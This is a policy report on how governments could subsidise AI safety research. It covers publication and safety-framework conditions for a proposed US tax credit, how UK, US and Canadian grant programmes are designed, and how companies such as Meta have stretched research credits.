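Findings that speed up capability research are harder to deal with. Almost any useful finding about how models work could help someone build a more capable one, as training on human feedback did. If that were enough to justify secrecy, companies could withhold most of their best work. Delaying publication seems justified only if independent experts expect a large gain in capability and little benefit to safety.

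The memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation makes publication "subject to appropriate security considerations and redaction protocols." It doesn't specify who would decide what to remove, whether a trade secret would count as a security matter, or whether readers would be told about the cuts. Haykel leaves the standards for publication to the Treasury and the IRS. On a generous reading of the redaction clause, a company could remove the crucial step from every paper and still collect the full credit.

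Developers have already argued with outside evaluators about similar questions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. One person with knowledge of past dealings said that outsiders can need information the companies treat as crucial intellectual property to judge a model's risk.

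OpenAI said it usually removes secret details but lets reviewers disclose when it has made large cuts, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work.

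The credit should at least require companies to mark each cut and give a reason. California's SB 53, a 2025 law about large developers' safety documents, similarly requires a company to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. SB 53 also allows cuts to protect trade secrets, but a subsidy shouldn't, because a company that wants to keep a trade secret can leave that project out of its claim.

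An outside body should approve exceptions to the publication requirement. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a system for conference papers in which authors publish their evidence or, if that would be risky, show it to a confidential panel. The panel can reject secrecy it finds unnecessary. If even the panel can't see the evidence, the authors may not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. A tax credit could work similarly, with CAISI approving confidential sharing and companies getting no credit for findings they showed to nobody.

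### How other subsidies handle publication

The European Union allows a higher subsidy for research that companies publish. Under its *General Block Exemption Regulation* (2023), a member state can pay up to 50 percent of the cost of a large company's industrial research without asking the European Commission for approval. The limit rises to 65 percent if the company shares the results widely through conferences, publications, open-access repositories or free software.

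Since 2023, a company can also qualify for the 15 points by licensing its protected results to anyone in Europe, on equal terms and at a market price. This is close to Arbel's idea of compulsory patent licences for safety methods. A company can get the 15 points only once, so one that already qualifies by working with a university or a smaller firm gets no more points by publishing. The regulation is due to expire at the end of December 2026, and the Commission has drafted a replacement.

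American research awards for small businesses protect secrecy instead, because these firms often depend on a single invention. For at least 20 years after the award, the government may use the company's data but generally may not disclose it to outsiders. These terms may attract more applicants, but they would defeat much of the purpose of a safety subsidy.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most US government medical research, require papers from the research they fund to be free to read. The NIH first requested this in 2005, but researchers submitted less than 4 percent of eligible papers. Congress made it compulsory in 2008, and by 2012 about three quarters of papers complied. Researchers could still wait a year after publication before making a paper free, but the NIH ended that delay in July 2025. Under a separate rule, researchers are to share their data when they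 publish or when the grant ends, whichever comes first.

Other people seem to use research more when they can get it freely. Kevin Bryan and Yasin Ozcan found that the 2008 rule increased patents' citations of NIH-funded research by 12 to 27 percent. In a 2013 paper, Heidi Williams studied human genes that the company Celera had sequenced before a public project did. Celera restricted use of these genes for two years at most, but Williams estimated that this reduced later research and product development on them by 20 to 30 percent. Even a short period of exclusive control can therefore reduce later work long after it ends.

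There is much less evidence on whether companies turn down subsidies to avoid publishing. Since 2000, US patent applications have normally become public after 18 months, but inventors who seek no foreign patent can opt out. Stuart Graham and Deepak Hegde found that most eligible inventors did not opt out. But a patent still protects an invention after publication, while publishing a safety method ends its protection as a trade secret. AI developers could therefore respond much less favorably to a publication rule.

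It is better to require full publication, with approved exceptions, for the whole credit, because the government would otherwise pay for some findings that nobody else could use. If Congress worried that few companies would claim the credit, the EU's extra payment would be a useful model. Companies could receive a 15 percent credit for all qualifying research and another 10 percent for published work.

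### Papers that meet the rule but help nobody

A company could do real research and still publish nothing useful. It might describe an experiment on an obsolete model, or leave out the one setting that made a method work. AI makes this easier because it can turn a thin result into a respectable-looking paper. If a paper that costs a few hundred dollars to produce can secure a $250,000 credit on a $1 million project, a publication rule alone will not ensure quality.

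Academic conferences already have a similar problem. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. The public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers, even though the organisers limited each author to five. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI tools let people make progress on important problems without understanding them, and predicts many more mediocre papers. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, now limits authors to 20 papers each, or one if they are new to the field's major conferences.

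STOC also requires authors to put their names on submissions, let the organisers post them publicly and record a video explaining the work. A video would show that a company's researchers understood their paper, but not whether the result was trivial. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to make authors disclose in detail how they used AI. That could help reviewers decide what to check, but a good safety method is just as useful if AI found it.

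Replication is a stronger test. Suppose CAISI randomly chose two of the 40 projects run by the $40 million developer each year and paid an independent team $200,000 to repeat each one. This would cost $400,000 a year, or 4 percent of the $10 million credit. The teams would check whether the company had published enough for others to repeat the work. The company shouldn't lose its credit if an honest result later proves wrong, because that penalty would discourage risky research.

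With two checks a year, each project has a one-in-20 chance of selection. If the only penalty were losing that project's $250,000 credit, the expected cost of withholding a key detail would be $12,500. CAISI should therefore examine a company's other projects when one fails a check.

Replication cannot show that a finding is valuable, so expert reviewers would have to reject trivial work. They might also reject unusual work that later proved important. AI can reduce the work of reviewing as well as writing. STOC lets reviewers use it to check proofs and earlier research, although they must still make their own judgments.

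Adoption by other developers is harder to fake than a publication, since a company has little reason to use a rival's method unless it works. But adoption can take years, and research on a rare danger may have few users even if it is excellent. Citations would come sooner, but companies could inflate them by publishing more low-effort papers.

The government could pay most of the credit on publication and hold back the rest until someone outside the company had reproduced or adopted the work. The developer with $40 million in eligible spending would receive 20 percent, or $8 million, on publication and up to another 5 percent, or $2 million, later. Holding back part of the credit would give the company a reason to help others use its findings, but it would also delay payment for good research that is expensive to repeat.

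### The public safety framework

The proposal's other condition requires each company to maintain a public Responsible Scaling Policy. Haykel calls this document a Preparedness Framework and adds one element to the memo's seven: statements of what the company will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required a similar document from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The requirement concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

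| Element of the proposed framework | What SB 53 already requires |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
| Action when a model crosses a threshold | Thresholds and safeguards |
| Security | Protection of unreleased models against theft |
| Incident response | Yes, for critical safety incidents |
| Human oversight | Internal governance, but not oversight of every system |
| Transparency | A separate report when the developer releases a new model |
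| Ethical commitments | No |
| Bias and fair treatment of users | No |

For the largest developers, the condition would mainly add material on ethics and bias. It would add more for developers below California's thresholds, but a small company that studies other people's models would have to write a risk policy for models it doesn't have. Congress could avoid this by limiting the condition to companies that release their own powerful models.

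The condition is also weaker than SB 53 in that it only requires companies to publish and maintain a framework. California requires large developers to follow theirs and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. If the credit also depended on compliance, the $40 million developer would have $10 million at stake. That would give it a much stronger incentive to follow its framework, but also a reason to commit to very little in it.

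In 2025, the research group SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 percent. All twelve would probably meet a condition that listed topics without setting a standard for each. The condition would matter more if Congress overrode state AI laws, because the credit might then be the main federal incentive to publish a framework, though only for developers that chose to claim it.

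## Running a grant programme that includes companies

A government that gives grants for safety research has to choose the problems, decide who may apply, set the share of the cost it will pay and pick the projects. It also needs terms for computing power, payment and ownership of the results. H.R. 6402 would leave most of this to the National Academy of Sciences. Funders in Britain, Canada and the United States have already made these choices, though mostly with universities in mind.

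The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public bodies, philanthropists and companies. New partners later raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs risky research, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme aims to have AI agents model critical computer and physical systems and verify that those systems are secure, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

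In the United States, the National Science Foundation ran the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with help from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and announced $10.9 million in awards in 2023. Canada's AI safety institute funds research through CIFAR, a research charity. Four new CIFAR projects will each receive C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

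| Programme | Money | Can companies apply? | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK) | £27 million | Yes, but they may get an investment instead of a grant | 60 projects |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | Yes, including large ones | £2 million to £3.5 million per team offered in 2026 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $10.9 million in 2023 | No, only universities and nonprofits | University-led projects |
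| Canada's safety institute programme | C$165,000 a year for each new project | The four newest projects all have university leaders | 16 projects |

### Choosing the problems

The Alignment Project asked two broad questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists more specific topics, but the institute also considered ideas outside the list.

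ARIA began with a more detailed plan for Safeguarded AI, with separate strands for mathematics, machine learning and applications. In June 2025 it invited bids for a single team to lead the machine-learning strand, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). By the end of the year it had moved away from that strand, and it has since turned the applications towards cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. A detailed plan lets projects build on one another, but the funder may choose the wrong approach, and teams can waste weeks bidding for work it no longer wants.

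Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied US Air Force research awards to small firms and found some support for letting applicants choose their own topics. In some competitions, firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Winning one of these raised a firm's chances of getting venture capital and further military contracts, whereas winning a conventional competition, in which the Air Force specified the technology, had no measurable effect on either.

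Those are measures of commercial success, so they are an imperfect guide to safety research. Even so, a funder outside the leading developers probably knows too little about their unreleased models to specify every project. Most of the money seems better spent on broad questions, with some set aside for a few narrow competitions for tools that everyone needs.

The choice of problem also affects how much new research a grant produces. An earlier British scheme, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, asked universities and nonprofits for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants can easily promise this, but a funder can make the promise more likely to be true by choosing problems that developers have little commercial reason to study, such as early theory or weaknesses that all their models share.

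### Whether companies may apply

Companies have engineers and computing power that few universities can match, and a developer has full access to its own models. Some start-ups also specialise in safety testing. But a rich developer may use a grant for work it would have done anyway, and a company has more reason than a university to keep its results to itself.

Companies could apply to the Alignment Project, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) warned that they might receive venture capital in exchange for a stake in the company, instead of a grant. Investors can support a product that a research grant couldn't, but they want a return, so they are unlikely to fund the early work that most needs public money.

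British subsidy law also usually limits a company to £315,000 in small grants of this kind over three financial years. A company that had already received £200,000 could get only £115,000 more, far below the Alignment Project's usual maximum of £1 million.

The standard grant agreement from DSIT, Britain's science ministry, also requires the funded work to be non-commercial and bars the recipient from using the grant to subsidise its other business. A start-up that planned to sell a new safety test to developers might be unable to sign the agreement.

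ARIA accepts applications from small, medium and large companies. Its 2026 cybersecurity call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building secure systems, and £2 million to £3 million to a team that would attack those systems. Awards of this size could pay for a serious engineering project, which would be difficult under the £315,000 limit.

### What grants do to a firm's own research

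The best evidence for grants to companies comes from small grants. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Howell studied energy start-ups that applied to the US Department of Energy for research awards. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, so Howell could compare firms just above the cut-off with firms just below it. A first award of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10 percent to 19 percent. It also increased patenting and the firm's chance of earning revenue.

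The effects were larger for firms that had more trouble raising money. Howell thinks the award helped because it paid for a prototype, which showed investors whether the technology worked. A second award of about $1 million did much less, with a small effect on patents and no clear effect on venture capital. A first grant might help a safety start-up in the same way, but it may make less difference than it did in energy because investors are already eager to fund AI companies.

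Scott Wallsten (2000) reached a much less favorable result for the same federal award scheme, which several agencies run. Firms that do more research win more awards, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. Wallsten corrected for this using differences in how much award money was available in each firm's field. He found that awards displaced the firms' own research spending roughly dollar for dollar. His sample for this estimate was small and consisted of publicly traded firms, which can raise money more easily than Howell's start-ups. He also noted that some firms might have cut their research without the award.

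Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied larger sums in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, using data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms. Defence budgets change largely for political and military reasons, so the study used changes in defence research spending to separate the effect of public money from other influences on private research. When government funding for an industry's research rose by 10 percent, private funding rose by around 5 percent. Employment of researchers also rose, so the money didn't just go into higher pay.

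That result doesn't transfer well to AI safety. A defence company expects the government to buy what it develops, but nobody has promised to buy alignment research. The percentages also become implausible when public funding is much smaller than private spending. If developers spent $1 billion a year on safety research, the result would imply that a 10 percent increase in the Alignment Project, costing about $3.6 million, would raise their spending by 5 percent, or $50 million.

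The publicly traded firms Wallsten studied, though small, resemble a leading AI developer more than the start-ups Howell studied do. A sensible rule would be to give cash grants to small companies and let large developers join as unpaid partners that supply staff time or model access. An exception might make sense for a project that only a large developer can do and that it has clearly decided not to pay for.

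### How much the company should pay

The Alignment Project pays all of a project's eligible costs. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, lists staff, materials, software, data, computing and travel as eligible, and lets applicants add 20 percent of their labour costs for overheads without further paperwork. Full funding suits universities and nonprofits, which often have no other money for the work. Funders more often require companies to contribute to the costs, as the European Union's subsidy rules do.

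A company that contributes to a project's cost shows that it takes the project seriously. But if the funder always pays the same share, it favors projects with commercial value, just as a flat-rate tax credit does. If the funder pays half, a company would turn down a $1 million project worth $300,000 to it. It would accept $500,000 for a $1 million project worth $900,000 to it, although slightly more than $100,000 would have been enough.

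The funder could instead ask each applicant for the smallest grant it would accept, and favor lower requests when two proposals are equally good. Applicants would still overstate their minimum, but competition would limit how much. This works poorly if only one company can do the research.

A matching rule does little to change a large developer's budget. A developer that spends $40 million a year on safety research could count $1 million of work it had already planned as its half of a $2 million project. To prevent this, the funder would need to see the developer's research plan from before the call opened and count only additions to it. DSIT makes recipients declare third-party contributions and get its consent before accepting them, which helps stop two funders paying for the same work but doesn't show what the recipient would have spent anyway.

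### Selecting the projects

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. First-round applicants had at most 1,200 words to describe the problem, their plan and their budget, so the roughly 700 teams rejected at that stage had spent little time applying.

Reviewers judged each proposal's relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and whether the team could deliver it. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed them one week for the first stage, or about 160 applications per working day. At that pace reviewers can remove weak proposals but may miss a good idea from an unfamiliar field.

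A researcher from the institute then helped each shortlisted team improve its proposal. These researchers didn't sit on the final panel, because they might have favored projects they had helped shape.

Conflicts of interest among the funders are harder to remove. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all support the Alignment Project, and each funder may score applications by its own criteria. A developer could favor research that helps its products, reject a team that had embarrassed it, or learn about a competitor's idea from an application. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence the choice of projects, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. A written rule would be better than a promise, and it could require companies to pay into a common fund and let a panel with none of their employees decide how to spend it.

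Such a panel would lose some expertise, since many of the people who know the subject best work for developers. Danielle Li (2017) studied this trade-off in about 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers favored applicants whose work was related to their own, but they were also better at judging that work. The benefit of their knowledge seemed to slightly outweigh the harm from their bias. An AI funder could ask developers' staff for written comments on technical questions and leave the scoring to others. Applicants should be able to name a competitor that won't be shown their proposals.

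Awards can also arrive too late, because a developer can release a new model while applicants wait. The Alignment Project planned to notify applicants by November 19, 2025. The British government announced the awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* on February 20, 2026, more than five months after the application deadline. Some winners may have heard earlier.

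ARIA's latest cybersecurity call is quicker. Teams can apply at any time, and ARIA reviews proposals every quarter. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, it planned to decide by November 30 on proposals that arrived by October 31, 2026. But ARIA compares fewer proposals at once, so it has to judge whether a better one will arrive next quarter. It may fund nothing in a given round.

### Supplying computing power and model access

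The Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits as well as cash, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Credits can be more useful than cash if the supplier reserves chips that are hard to rent, and they ensure that the funding is spent on computing. But they tie researchers to one supplier and its prices, and a team can't use leftover credits to hire another engineer.

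A funder should be careful about counting computing power as a company's share of the cost. Suppose a developer receives $1 million in cash and contributes computing time with a list price of $1 million. If the time costs the developer only $400,000 to supply, the developer is paying 29 percent of the real cost, not half. When chips are scarce, the real cost to the developer can be higher than the list price. The Alignment Project avoids the problem by excluding contributions in kind from the costs it pays. A funder could also value chip time at a standard rate.

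Interpretability research requires access to a model's internals, which cloud credits don't provide for leading models. Developers sell access to their strongest models' outputs but usually not to their internals. Researchers can study models that anyone may download, but their findings may not apply to stronger ones.

A public programme can come to depend heavily on AI developers. In October 2026 the British government announced a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). At face value, those credits would make up as much as two thirds of the laboratory's combined resources. Researchers who rely on them have a reason not to offend either company.

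Before it awards a grant, the funder should therefore get the developer's written promise of access for the whole project. The agreement should require the developer to keep the same version of the model available, so that researchers can repeat their experiments, and should bar it from withdrawing access because it dislikes a finding. If a government also adopted a safety tax credit, it could require large developers that claim the credit to give access to researchers with public grants. Outside researchers' access would then be more secure than when it depends on a developer's goodwill.

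### Paying as the work proceeds

DSIT pays monthly, after the recipient has paid for the work and delivered it. This protects public money, but a small company has to find the cash to cover the delay. Suppose a start-up spends £50,000 a month from January 1. It has until about mid-February to claim for January, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim. If the money arrives in mid-March, the start-up has already spent about £125,000. The AI Security Institute may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases, but an advance should be normal for small companies.

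A milestone should be a completed experiment, not a successful result. If a team got paid only when its method worked, it would choose projects that were likely to succeed or exaggerate its findings. Under ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, applicants propose their own milestones, and ARIA settles them with the winning team at the start. ARIA asks for brief progress and cost reports every quarter, whereas DSIT asks for a performance report every month. Monthly reports could take up a noticeable part of a two-person team's time.

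Funders can also commit the money in stages. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, promised two new AI laboratories about £8 million each at first, with the rest of a possible £60 million depending on an assessment in autumn 2026. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supports long projects under *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) through one-year gifts, which it expects to renew if the work goes well.

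Paying grants in stages limits the loss when a project fails, and Howell's results suggest that small first awards are a good use of money. But a researcher may not leave a secure job for funding that could end in a year. DSIT's agreement is even less secure, because either side can end it with 30 working days' notice. A longer notice period for salary funding would cost little and make hiring easier.

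### Who owns the results

Under DSIT's agreement, the recipient owns the results. The government gets a free, permanent and worldwide licence to use them in support of other projects, and may publish them or license them to others. If a company discovered a good safety method, the government could pass it to other developers even if the company never published it.

A large company might refuse these terms, partly because of how DSIT has drafted them. The licence covers all material that the recipient produces during the funding period. Another clause lets the recipient keep ownership of work unconnected with the grant, but doesn't clearly exclude that work from the licence. If the licence is read literally, a £100,000 grant could give the government rights to the code of a company's next commercial model. DSIT presumably didn't intend this, but the company couldn't negotiate better wording,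 because the agreement is standard and not open to negotiation, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. A programme for companies should limit the licence to the funded project and anything needed to use its results.

American law gives companies more protection. Recipients of federal research grants can usually keep the patents on their inventions, and the government's free licence covers only use by the government or on its behalf, so a competing developer would still need the owner's permission to use an invention. These terms would probably attract more companies, but would do less to spread safety methods unless the grant also required publication or fair licensing.

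A funder can also settle ownership separately for each project, as the US Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612* does for a programme on AI in science. Separate terms make sense for a few large projects with valuable technology, but legal negotiations over 60 small grants could easily delay the research.

A grant programme also needs a rule for takeovers, because a large developer may buy a safety start-up for its staff. DSIT can stop paying, or demand its money back, if a new owner would seriously harm the project, would be ineligible for the grant or would raise national security concerns. After a takeover, the government's licence could let other researchers continue the work.

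### Public money beside private money

Private funding for safety research is large compared with these programmes. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million to one nonprofit, Resolution. The Alignment Project is worth $36 million and Safeguarded AI $79 million, at about $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by the pound and dollar figures for OpenAI's contribution. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and others have also created a $10 million fund for research on the safety of systems with many AI agents.

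Developers' own budgets are even larger. If Anthropic uses about $1 billion of computing power a year for safety work, the Alignment Project's entire budget would cover roughly two weeks of it. Public grants can't match that spending, so they are most useful for independent research and for problems that developers neglect.

In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million (about $161 million) for Britain's AI Security Institute, to fund testing, research and work on technical standards rather than grants specifically. The institute had expected to open a second round of the Alignment Project in summer 2026, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely this year, though it expects to offer more academic grants. Companies may therefore gain little from the extra money.

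Public grants can replace private donations as well as add to them. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne (2011) studied more than 8,000 American charities and estimated that each extra dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 75 cents, mainly because the charities did less fundraising. Safety nonprofits may differ, since a few large donors provide much of their money and can easily see who else is funding them. Those donors can move their money elsewhere when a government steps in, but the field still gains if they move it to other safety research.

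Grants seem most likely to replace private money when the recipient already has rich supporters. One of the Alignment Project's 60 grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which had launched with about $30 million from private donors. The grant may have paid for a project that LawZero would otherwise have postponed, or it may have freed donors' money for something else. A grant to a little-known team with no other backer is less likely to replace private money, though it is not necessarily a better choice scientifically.

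The institute could find out more by following the 41 shortlisted teams that it didn't fund. If most of them found private money and did the research anyway, its grants are probably largely replacing private funding. If most of them dropped the research, more public money would probably produce more of it.

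## How companies could game the subsidy and how to prevent it

A grant funder normally sees a plan and a budget before it pays. With a tax credit, the company spends the money first, then decides which costs were research and claims them on its tax return. The government may check the claim years later, or never. This allows relabelling, in which a company reports existing or unrelated costs as qualifying spending. People are already arguing about how broadly one AI developer can apply the existing research credit.

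### Meta's data centres

On September 30, 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta treats its AI data centres as experiments that could fail, which lets it claim the research credit on the chips it buys for them. The reporters relied on securities filings and four people with knowledge of Meta's operations (Dina 2026, *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments*). Meta began making these claims two years earlier. Some of its finance staff doubted that the IRS would accept them.

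The credit covers supplies used in research, but generally not equipment. A data-centre chip looks like equipment, since it runs for years and gradually loses value. Meta reportedly gets around this by classifying its data centres as "pilot models". The Treasury's regulation, which Tax Notes reprints, defines a pilot model as "any representation or model of a product", including a fully functional one, that a company produces to resolve uncertainty while developing or improving the product.

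Meta has declined to say what makes its data centres experimental, so its full legal argument isn't public. Meta could draw on two other rules in the IRS's *Research Expenditures* (2014). Under the first, research costs can qualify whatever the company later does with the result, including selling or using it. Under the second, the general bar on counting depreciable property doesn't exclude costs that otherwise qualify. On this reading, a company that doesn't know whether a new design will work can count the cost of building it, then use it in its business for years.

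This probably doesn't cover Meta's chips. The 2014 rules apply to the deduction for research, and the credit separately excludes depreciable supplies. The Tax Adviser explained when the Treasury proposed the rules that costs stop qualifying once the company has resolved the uncertainty, although they can still qualify after production starts if uncertainty remains. A company building its tenth data centre to the same design would struggle to show that it does. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has told investors that its AI investments are speeding up every major part of the business, which suggests that they are not experimental.

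Past cases help Meta only a little. The Tax Adviser describes one in which the Tax Court let a car-parts maker, TG Missouri, count moulds it had bought from outside toolmakers. But TG Missouri sold the moulds to its customers, whereas Meta keeps its chips. *Research Credit Audits* (Roberson, Donatello and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 case, *George*, in which the court let a poultry producer count the feed for experimental chickens as part of the cost of a pilot model. That case differs from Meta's because feed is used up in the experiment, while a chip can serve customers long afterwards.

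How much Meta saved by claiming for data centres is also uncertain. The note on *Income Taxes* in its 2025 accounts records $3.912 billion of research credits, up from about $2 billion in 2024 and $700 million in 2023, but doesn't separate data centres from salaries, which are what most companies claim for. Collins reported that Meta saved $6 billion from data centres, but that appears to be the total of all its research credits for 2024 and 2025, so the saving from data centres is probably lower. Even so, ITEP, a think tank critical of corporate tax breaks, calculates that Meta's 2025 credits equal about a sixth of the yearly national cost of the corporate research credit.

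Meta has defended itself publicly in general terms. A spokesman said that the company had invested $200 billion in research and development over five years and that, like other companies of its size, it uses incentives Congress created decades ago. Its auditor, EY, approved the approach and has since pitched it to other companies. A research-credit specialist at another advisory firm called the claim more or less absurd, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Meta usa data centers de IA para pagar menos impostos* (2026), a Portuguese version of the Times article. Steve Wamhoff argues in ITEP's *Meta’s Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers* that Congress never meant the credit to pay for whatever equipment a technology company needs.

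No court has ruled on the data-centre claims, and there is no public sign that the IRS has challenged them. Meta's tax years from 2020 onward remain open to examination. At the end of 2025, the company had $16.45 billion of tax benefits that it thought the authorities might not accept. It attributed these mainly to research credits and transfer pricing (the prices that a group's companies charge one another), so the total doesn't show how much of the research credit Meta expects to lose.

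### Mark Zuckerberg's stock options

Meta is fighting the IRS over an older research claim. In 2013 it claimed as a research expense $4.1 billion of stock options that Zuckerberg had exercised, arguing that he had helped invent software such as Facebook's News Feed. The IRS wants to recover the $355 million in tax that this saved, according to a Times passage quoted in *How Meta Uses A.I. Data Centres to Avoid Billions in Federal Taxes* (Heer, 2026).

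The IRS warned examiners in its *Audit Techniques Guide* (2005) that pay for supervisors above the first line of management usually doesn't qualify. Meta's argument avoids this problem because it is based on what Zuckerberg invented, not whom he supervised. But the amount claimed depended mostly on Facebook's share price when he exercised his options. If the price had been twice as high, the same inventing would have earned a much larger credit.

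The dispute also shows how slowly the government can recover money. According to Meta's accounts, the IRS sent it a notice in March 2018 covering 2011 to 2013. Among other things, the notice objected to "certain tax credits", presumably including this one. Meta challenged the notice in the Tax Court, and the case remains open 13 years after the tax year in question.

### Relabelling in China and errors in Britain

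The best measurement of relabelling comes from *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which used companies' tax returns to study a Chinese tax cut called InnoCom. From 2008, a certified high-technology company paid 15 percent tax instead of 25 percent if its research spending reached a set share of its sales: 3 percent for large companies, 4 percent for medium ones and 6 percent for small ones.

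Suppose a large company has sales of 1 billion yuan, taxable profit of 80 million and research spending of 25 million, which is 5 million short of the threshold of 3 percent of sales. If it moves 5 million of office costs into its research accounts, it saves 8 million yuan in tax without doing any more research.

Many companies reported research spending just above the thresholds for the tax cut. Chen and colleagues compared this cluster with the pattern they would otherwise expect, and estimated that the tax cut raised reported research in 2011 by 25 percent at large companies, 17 percent at medium ones and 10 percent at small ones. Chinese accounts list research as one kind of administrative expense, so the researchers checked whether companies were relabelling other administrative expenses as research. Those other expenses dropped sharply just above the thresholds, as they would if companies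 were relabelling them.

Chen and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that 24.2 percent of reported research was relabelled. They found no sign that companies had moved sales between years to reach the threshold, and the tax authority's invoice records made it hard to invent expenses. Companies mostly relabelled real costs as research, which would also be the easiest method for an AI developer.

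The Chinese estimate may not carry over to a flat 25 percent credit, because a threshold gives a company just below it a very strong incentive to relabel spending, and China's tax enforcement was probably weaker than that of the United States. The estimate is a better guide to the risk of relabeling under the rule in Haykel's example, which gives a developer that exceeds last year's total the credit on everything it spends.

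HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, measures both fraud and honest mistakes in research claims. It checks a random sample, so its results don't depend on which companies looked suspicious. About half the claims in its first sample, which covered 2020–21, had something wrong with them, but fewer than 10 percent showed signs of fraud. For small and medium-sized companies in 2021–22, error and fraud accounted for over a quarter of claims. Almost a third of the sampled claims failed completely because the company had done no qualifying research, according to NotLtd's *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud*. Claims prepared with a specialist adviser were slightly worse than the rest.

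Across all companies, error and fraud fell from 17.6 percent of the cost of the UK's R&D tax relief (£1.34 billion) in 2021–22 to 9.9 percent (£759 million) in 2022–23, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). BDO's *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims* gives HMRC's estimate for 2024–25 as 5.9 percent, or £481 million of £8.2 billion. That estimate is partly a projection because random checks take years to finish. HMRC's annual report of July 2026 projects a further fall, according to ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). The government's auditor still considered the 2024–25 level material and had raised concerns about error and fraud every year since 2019–20, according to Ross Martin, a tax information service.

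Since August 2023, companies have had to describe their projects to HMRC, break down the costs and name any adviser who helped. Most new claimants must also tell HMRC that they plan to claim within six months of the end of their accounting period. The government cut the relief for most small companies in April 2023 and merged its two main schemes a year later, while HMRC put more staff on checking claims. These changes probably all helped, but they came close together and lower rates also make false claims less profitable, so the fall doesn't show which measure worked.

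### How a developer could inflate a safety claim

Product testing is the easiest cost to relabel as safety research. Before every release, a developer checks that its model answers questions correctly and doesn't crash. If the developer calls these checks "reliability evaluation", they sound like one of the eight fields in the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation. If the developer that spends $40 million a year on safety research adds $6 million of such tests to its claim, it gains about $1.2 million after giving up part of its deduction. A safety credit would need to exclude routine quality testing, as the existing credit does.

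Companies could also retitle their staff. If ten engineers paid $500,000 each became "alignment engineers" without changing their work, the company could add $5 million to its claim and receive almost $1 million more in subsidy. An auditor who looked only at job titles and an organisation chart would miss this. The engineers' code and experiments would be harder to disguise, but the auditor would need to understand them.

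AI developers pay many researchers partly in stock, which makes salaries easier to inflate, sometimes by accident. Meta's claim for Zuckerberg shows what can happen when the stock price rises. Suppose a researcher receives options worth $200,000 and later makes $2 million by exercising them. A 25 percent credit would be $50,000 if it were based on the options' value when granted, and $500,000 if it were based on the later gain. The research is the same in both cases, so the law should use the value when granted.

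Companies have the most discretion when they divide the cost of shared computing power. If a developer spends $200 million on a cluster of chips and uses 5 percent of it for safety, the true cost of the safety work is $10 million. By assigning the safety team a bigger share of idle time, failed jobs and general maintenance, the developer could raise this to 8 percent, or $16 million. The extra credit would be $1.5 million, and each assumption behind it might look reasonable on its own. A safety credit should therefore set one rule for dividing idle time and maintenance, preferably in proportion to the jobs each team ran.

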